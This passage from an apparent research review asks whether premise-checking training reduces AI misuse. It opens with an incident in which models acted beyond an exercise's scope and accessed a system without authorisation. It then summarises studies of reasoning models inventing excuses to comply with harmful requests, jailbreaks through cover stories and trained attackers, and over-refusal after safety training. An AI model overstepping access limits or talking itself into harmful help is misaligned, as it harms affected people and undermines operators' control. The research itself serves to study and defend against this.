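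In one of those tests, separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. They classified 79% of the pieces as real. During the incident, the original model clearly described evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. This gap probably overstates the bias because, unlike the original model, the copies were asked directly and hadn't seen the statement that there was no internet access. A reasonable reader who trusted that statement would also interpret the evidence differently.

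A second test gives more reason to doubt that noticing a falsehood changes the response. Anthropic replayed the incident from a point just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan and added stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11% without the added signs, but it continued acting outside the exercise about 45% of the time in both cases. Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet made it abandon its original route in every replay, and in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated alternative.

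A model can get one fact right and still act on a false claim that it never checked. For Opus 4.7, that claim was about permission. When questioned, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the authorisation, it always answered that it had none. In replays, extra evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model interacted with the company's system (69% without the evidence and 67% with it). A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

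Anthropic assessed its own models and relied heavily on other language models to classify the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

The internal model's behaviour suggests that agents also need a way to stop. After its intended target went offline, the model kept looking for other targets. When Anthropic replayed this point and gave the model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it used the command within four turns every time.

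Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, the model has to work out what follows, whereas the instruction still applies. But an instruction can lose its effect over a long task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it which systems were in scope immediately before its next action, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

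## Experiments on whether premise checking reduces misuse

To test the transfer argument directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on a mix of honest false-premise questions and sound ones, and the other on the same number of ordinary questions. Neither copy would see a harmful request in training. The researchers would then measure how often each copy gives harmful help when asked for it and how often it refuses legitimate requests.

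The test should include several kinds of request. If training has taught the model to check premises, refusals should rise mainly for requests that rely on a false claim the model can check. If training has only made the model more suspicious, refusals should rise for every kind.

| Request for a novel's full text | If the model checks premises | If it just refuses more |
|---|---|---|
| A 2015 novel, "the copyright has expired" (false) | More refusals | More refusals |
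| A 2015 novel, "I wrote it" (uncheckable) | Little change | More refusals |
| An 1850 novel, "the copyright has expired" (true) | Little change | More refusals |

To reliably detect a fall in harmful compliance from 20% to 15%, the test would also need about 900 requests per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same requests.

None of the studies below does all of this. Among the training studies, Chen, Gao and colleagues come closest, because their models learned to reject illogical requests for letters that would have misled patients. But their test requests contained the same mistake as the training requests, which was to treat two names for one thing as two different things. They mention jailbreaking (getting a model to give help it would normally refuse, often by wrapping the request in a story or pretext) in a figure caption, but the benchmarks they list in the text don't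 include a jailbreak test, so the paper provides no evidence about other kinds of misuse.

### Premises that a model invents for itself

Training on harmless material can change how a model handles harmful requests, and in the clearest example the change was for the worse. *Self-Jailbreaking* compared reasoning models, made by extra training on mathematics, science or code, with the models they started from. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 plainly harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time and the reasoning models 60–95% of the time. In 20–60% of the reasoning models' harmful answers, depending on the model, the written reasoning contained at least one sentence giving a reason not to refuse.

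One user asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop. The model noted that this was a problem, then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the user had not said so.

Here the model introduces the unsupported premise itself. It is as if someone asked for the text of a 2015 novel and the model reasoned that the person was probably the author. The model can't verify this, and it has less reason to believe it than if the user had claimed it. A checker that looks only at the user's claims would miss this assumption, because it isn't in the request. The model would also have to check the assumptions in its own reasoning.

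Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failure. When asked whether the same requests were safe, the reasoning models correctly classified them as unsafe 95–99% of the time. In more than 85% of the cases with an invented excuse, the models had also identified the request as harmful or illegal in their reasoning.

To test whether the excuses matter, the researchers took 102 hand-checked examples from s1.1-7B and replaced each excuse with a regenerated sentence that made no excuse, keeping all the earlier text the same. They measured how the hidden states moved along two directions, one associated with compliance and the other with the request's perceived harmfulness. The excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, while the replacement sentences barely changed either score.

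This is a cleaner comparison than that of bare requests and writing tasks in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, where the whole prompt differed. Some of the drop in the harmfulness score may occur because an excuse talks about harmless things. But when the researchers pushed the hidden states back towards "harmful" after an excuse, the model refused more often, which suggests that the change in the hidden states affects the answer.

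The s1.1 models learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, none of which contained the common excuse phrases that the researchers searched for. The 32-billion-parameter version was also much worse than the Qwen model it came from at pointing out the missing numbers in Fan and colleagues' mathematics problems. The two failures look alike because the model fills in missing information, either a number it needs to carry on with the problem or the user's reason for asking.

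If the same habit causes both, training on problems with missing premises might reduce both. Researchers could easily test this by adding some unanswerable problems to the 1,000 examples, retraining the model and running StrongREJECT again.

*Self-Jailbreaking* instead added 50 safety examples, which reasoned about harmful or sensitive requests, to the training of s1.1-7B. The resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss on science and mathematics tests. However, about 37% of its safe responses still contained an invented excuse. The model had become less compliant in general and refused despite still accepting a false premise. The main evaluation also had no harmless requests that look harmful, so it did not test whether the model now refuses too much.

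### Training on flawed reasoning

Innocent assumptions are only part of the problem. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, examined unsafe answers to requests from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes jailbreak prompts. In DeepSeek-R1, 93.7% of the unsafe answers came after reasoning that had recognised the risk. The researchers sorted such cases from five models into three groups:

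- In 37–41%, the model reinterpreted the user's purpose as harmless.
- In 57–59%, it decided that a warning would be enough, and answered.
- In 2–5%, it got tangled in the prompt's logic.

For DeepSeek-R1, harmless reinterpretation therefore accounts for about 38% of all unsafe answers (40.9% of 93.7%). That falls within the 20–60% range in *Self-Jailbreaking*, although the two studies used different requests and definitions. Some prompts presumably supplied a harmless-sounding story, so not every reinterpretation originated with the model.

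The warnings are harder to fix through premise checking, because the model may have understood the request correctly. They resemble the splinter example, in which GPT-5 warned of infection and then gave the instructions anyway. Even if premise training removed every harmless reinterpretation, more than half of these cases would remain.

Mao and colleagues' remedy, Chain-of-Guardrail, works on the step where the reasoning goes wrong. The model first answers a harmful request, and a classifier identifies the kind of failure. One version of the method, Safety Recomposition, rewrites the faulty analysis and the plan for the reply, while keeping the model's original recognition of the risk. The other, Safety Backtrack, leaves the faulty reasoning in place and adds a passage that questions it. The model then trains on only the added passage and the final reply:

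$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{added check and reply}}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and π_θ is the probability the model gives it. The faulty reasoning is part of the context *y*_{<t} but is left out of the sum, so the model is trained to recover from a bad assumption but not to write one.

The table shows results for Qwen3-32B. Its attack column covers one automated jailbreak method, which was the most successful of the five safety tests against the original model.

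| Version | Harmful answers, average of five tests | Harmful answers under the automated attack | Average score on four reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.8% | 80.4% | 85.8 |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.1% | 17.1% | 84.9 |
| Safety Backtrack | 9.9% | 23.2% | 83.6 |

Both versions greatly reduced harmful answers with little loss in reasoning ability. Practising recovery had no clear advantage over learning from corrected reasoning, which did better on this model and tied on Qwen3-8B. The training started from 15,000 harmful requests, so the results show that safety training works on such requests but don't test whether honesty training transfers to them. The main comparison also leaves out harmless requests that look harmful, so a model that distrusted every innocent explanation would do well on it.

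### Training a model to ignore the user's framing

Consistency training turns the comparison between a model's replies with and without a claim into a training method. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a plain request, then trained it to give the same answer when the request came with added text. For sycophancy, the added text was a user's preference for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. For jailbreaks, it was a pretext or other disguise around a harmful request.

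For the jailbreak training, the researchers kept only requests that the model refused when stated plainly but answered when disguised. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. The method can therefore extend good behaviour to new wordings, but it can't teach the model to refuse requests that it answers when they are stated plainly.

They also tried matching the hidden states instead of the replies. In an early experiment on a small Gemma model, copying in the hidden states from the plain question raised the share of wrong suggestions it resisted from 49% to 86%. Training then pushed the model to produce similar states by itself:

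$$\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\theta,t,l}(\text{disguised})-\mathbf{h}_{\theta_0,t,l}(\text{plain})\rVert^2\right]$$

Here **h** is the hidden state at token *t* and layer *l*, θ is the model being trained, and θ₀ is a fixed copy of the original. In practice, the researchers compared only the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

The two methods worked about equally well against sycophancy. Matching replies raised Gemma 3 27B's resistance to wrong suggestions from 67.8% to 79.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 86.0% to 89.2%. On jailbreaks, matching replies had a far larger effect, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show.

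| Version | Harmful answers, ClearHarm | Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Matching replies | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching hidden states | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

How much better the model became at telling harmful requests from harmless ones depends on which tests are compared. Here *d′* measures that ability, counting refusals of harmful requests as hits and refusals of harmless ones as false alarms. The harmful requests from WildGuardTest and the harmless ones from WildJailbreak are both elaborately worded, and on this pair *d′* went from about 2.1 to 2.0. Gemini seems to have become more likely to refuse any elaborately worded request. On ClearHarm and XSTest, *d′* rose from about 0.8 to 2.7, but XSTest's harmless requests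 are plainly worded, so a model can do well on this pair by refusing any disguised request.

These harmless requests were chosen to look harmful, and WildJailbreak supplied only 105, so the figures don't measure how often the models would refuse requests in ordinary use. Gemma 3 27B improved with a smaller increase in needless refusals, and its *d′* rose from about 1.8 to 2.1 on the elaborate pair. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce needless refusals, but they left these out to compare the methods on their own.

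The researchers trained separate models to resist sycophancy and jailbreaks, and they report no tests of either kind of model on the other problem. So it is unknown whether training Gemini to resist a user's wrong answer made it harder to jailbreak, or whether training it to resist jailbreaks made it less sycophantic.

Consistency training also differs from premise checking in that it teaches the model to answer as if the added text weren't there, whether or not the text is true. This resembles judging a reply by the harm it could do, regardless of what the user claims. Writing "I wrote it" then helps neither an impostor nor the real author. Ignoring the claim can be the wrong response to an honest mistake, since someone who believes that antibiotics cure flu needs a correction.

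### Consistency training on the model's own replies

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed where the training replies come from. In the older method, the model copies a stored reply to the plain request. In theirs, the model writes its own reply to the disguised request, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain request scores each token:

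$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\text{disguised})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},\text{plain})$$

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_T is the frozen copy. A large positive value means that the model has written a token to which the copy assigns a low probability, such as one that opens a harmful answer, and training makes that token less probable. The model therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes, which may differ from anything in a stored set of replies.

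Overall, three models chose the user's wrong answer on 15.4% of questions without training, 11.2% with the older method, and 8.1% with the new one. They would have made some of the errors that remained after the new training even without the user's suggestion. After training, Qwen3-8B chose the suggested wrong answer 8.6% of the time, but the suggestion accounted for only 2.5 percentage points of that, down from 10.3.

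The jailbreak test was much harder than a fixed list of prompts because the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each target, rewarding it for prompts that worked. The attacker then had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful tasks, and a single successful attempt counted as success on that task. This resembles a user who keeps changing their story until one works. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeded and each model's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems.

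| Model | Attacks that succeeded: untrained / older method / new method | Mathematics score: untrained / older method / new method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% / 16.9% / 0% | 89.2 / 87.6 / 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 12.0% / 1.2% | 80.8 / 57.4 / 59.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% / 0% / 0% | 90.6 / 6.8 / 88.4 |

The paper gives conflicting success rates for the older method. The appendix figures used here imply an average of 9.6%, while the main text gives 5% and the abstract implies 13%. The figures for the new method are consistent, but a result of 0 out of 83 is still compatible with a true rate of about 4%.

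The older method's perfect result on gpt-oss-20b means little, because the model lost most of its usefulness, scoring only 6.8% on mathematics it used to do well. The new method largely avoided that collapse, but Qwen3-8B still lost about 22 points on mathematics and 19 on a difficult science test, so the word "minimal" in the title doesn't fit that model's results. Han and colleagues also say the older method made gpt-oss-20b refuse too often, but they don't give refusal rates for harmless requests alongside the attack results.

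The third experiment is closer to a test of honest mistakes. A user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, apparently without realising that the tomatoes are a choking hazard. During training, the frozen copy is given the relevant safety fact and the model in training isn't, so the model learns to bring up the hazard unprompted. The test used subjects absent from the training, such as a different area of safety. The new method did better than ordinary fine-tuning on two of three models and matched it on the third. On harmless requests in the same subjects, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81, while the other two models' scores did not fall.

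Separate versions of Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b received this training and the jailbreak training. Running the tomato versions through the jailbreak test would come close to testing directly whether premise checking reduces misuse, but the main results test each version only on the problem it was trained for.

### Instructions to clarify first

Instructing a model to ask for clarification might be a simple safeguard when it can't tell whether a request is harmful. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models eight types of instruction, such as to refuse unsafe requests, answer directly, or ask when the user's intent is unclear. They kept the user requests the same and calculated discriminability (*d′*) and response bias (*c*) from how often each model refused unsafe and safe requests.

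The instructions mostly changed how ready the models were to refuse. After allowing for the other factors, the type of instruction explained about 29% of the remaining variation in *c* and 8% of that in *d′*. All 13 models were readier to refuse under "refuse" instructions than under "answer" instructions. More detailed instructions also made the models readier to refuse. The average *c* and *d′* under vague instructions correspond to refusing about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones, compared with about 80% and 5.8% under detailed instructions with a rule for uncertain cases.

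Average *d′* was lower under "clarify" instructions (2.28) than under "answer" instructions (2.46), but the scoring probably explains part of the difference. The analysis counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones, for a *d′* of about 2.5. If it instead asks a clarifying question in response to a quarter of the unsafe requests it used to refuse, its hit rate falls to 60% and *d′* to about 1.9, even though the questions give no harmful help. The study classified single replies, so it didn't measure whether models give harmful help after the user answers.

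The "clarify" instructions raised the share of replies containing questions from 32.3% under the other instructions to 47.4%. Both figures are uncertain because a small Llama model labelled the replies without seeing the requests. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 69% of a sample from three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The refusal analysis included only 28–30 requests for each of these three models, so the results mainly describe the ten open models.

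The pattern matches Wang and colleagues' findings on honest questions. But this experiment changed only the instructions, and training can achieve more than instructions alone, as it did with GRIL on incomplete mathematics problems.

### Training a classifier to state the user's purpose

A system can also infer what the user is trying to achieve before deciding whether a request is harmful. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers, which label requests but don't answer them. Human annotators read 1,275 difficult prompts, wrote one sentence about what each user wanted, and judged whether it was harmful.

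The best classifier used reinforcement learning. For each prompt, Llama-3.1-8B wrote some reasoning, a statement of the user's purpose and a label, and earned

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{label}}\times R_{\text{length}}\times R_{\text{intent}}$$

Another model set the last term by comparing the stated purpose with the annotator's. The terms are multiplied, so a wrong label scored zero however good the stated purpose was. The table shows F1 scores for spotting harmful requests, with the average taken over five benchmarks.

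| Training | Average | WildGuardTest | XSTest | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.749 | 0.762 | 0.904 | 0.516 |
| Fine-tuning on purposes and labels | 0.792 | 0.856 | 0.908 | 0.664 |
| Reinforcement learning, label reward | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.685 |
| Reinforcement learning, label and purpose rewards | 0.836 | 0.863 | 0.958 | 0.743 |

Adding a reward for stating an accurate purpose raised the average score by 0.018, while reinforcement learning with the label reward alone raised it by 0.069. The label-only version also had to state a purpose, so this comparison understates what thinking about purpose contributes. The extra reward helped most on XSTest, where many harmless requests contain alarming words, and on ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations. On WildGuardTest, which includes many disguised harmful requests, the score fell from 0.871 to 0.863, so there is little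 reason to think the reward helps much against a good cover story.

The fine-tuned classifier's errors suggest why cover stories are difficult. On WildGuardTest, 69% of its mistakes were harmful requests labelled safe, often because its statement of the request's purpose repeated the cover story. This is another case of accommodation, here of the user's stated reason for asking.

People find these judgements difficult too. When two annotators labelled the same prompt as safe or harmful, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The annotators also judged from the text alone. Ferrao and colleagues caution that the gains may not carry over to complete assistants, which must hold a conversation and decide how to respond to a harmful request.

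### How close the studies come to a direct test

The table ranks the studies by how little one would have to change to turn each into a direct test.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Main change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *Self-Jailbreaking* | Mathematics, science and code | Harmful requests | Train on false or missing premises |
| 2. Chen, Gao and colleagues | Illogical drug requests | The same mistake about other subjects | Test on other kinds of harmful request |
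| 3. Han and colleagues | Safety facts, wrong suggestions and jailbreaks, separately | Mainly the matching problem | Test the safety-fact models on jailbreaks |
| 4. Irpan and colleagues | Wrong suggestions and jailbreaks, separately | The matching problem | Train on false premises, then test on jailbreaks |
| 5. Ferrao and colleagues | The purpose of difficult requests | Labelling requests | Train an assistant on honest questions |
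| 6. Mao and colleagues | Harmful requests | Harmful requests | Train on honest questions |
| 7. Gupta and Tanwisuth | Nothing (instructions only) | Safe and unsafe requests | Replace the instructions with training |

*Self-Jailbreaking* found that training without safety content can raise harmful compliance by more than 50 points. This does not show that premise training would lower it by as much. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the plain requests, which leaves little room for improvement. A direct test would therefore need disguised requests, or a model like s1.1 that has already become more likely to comply with harmful requests.
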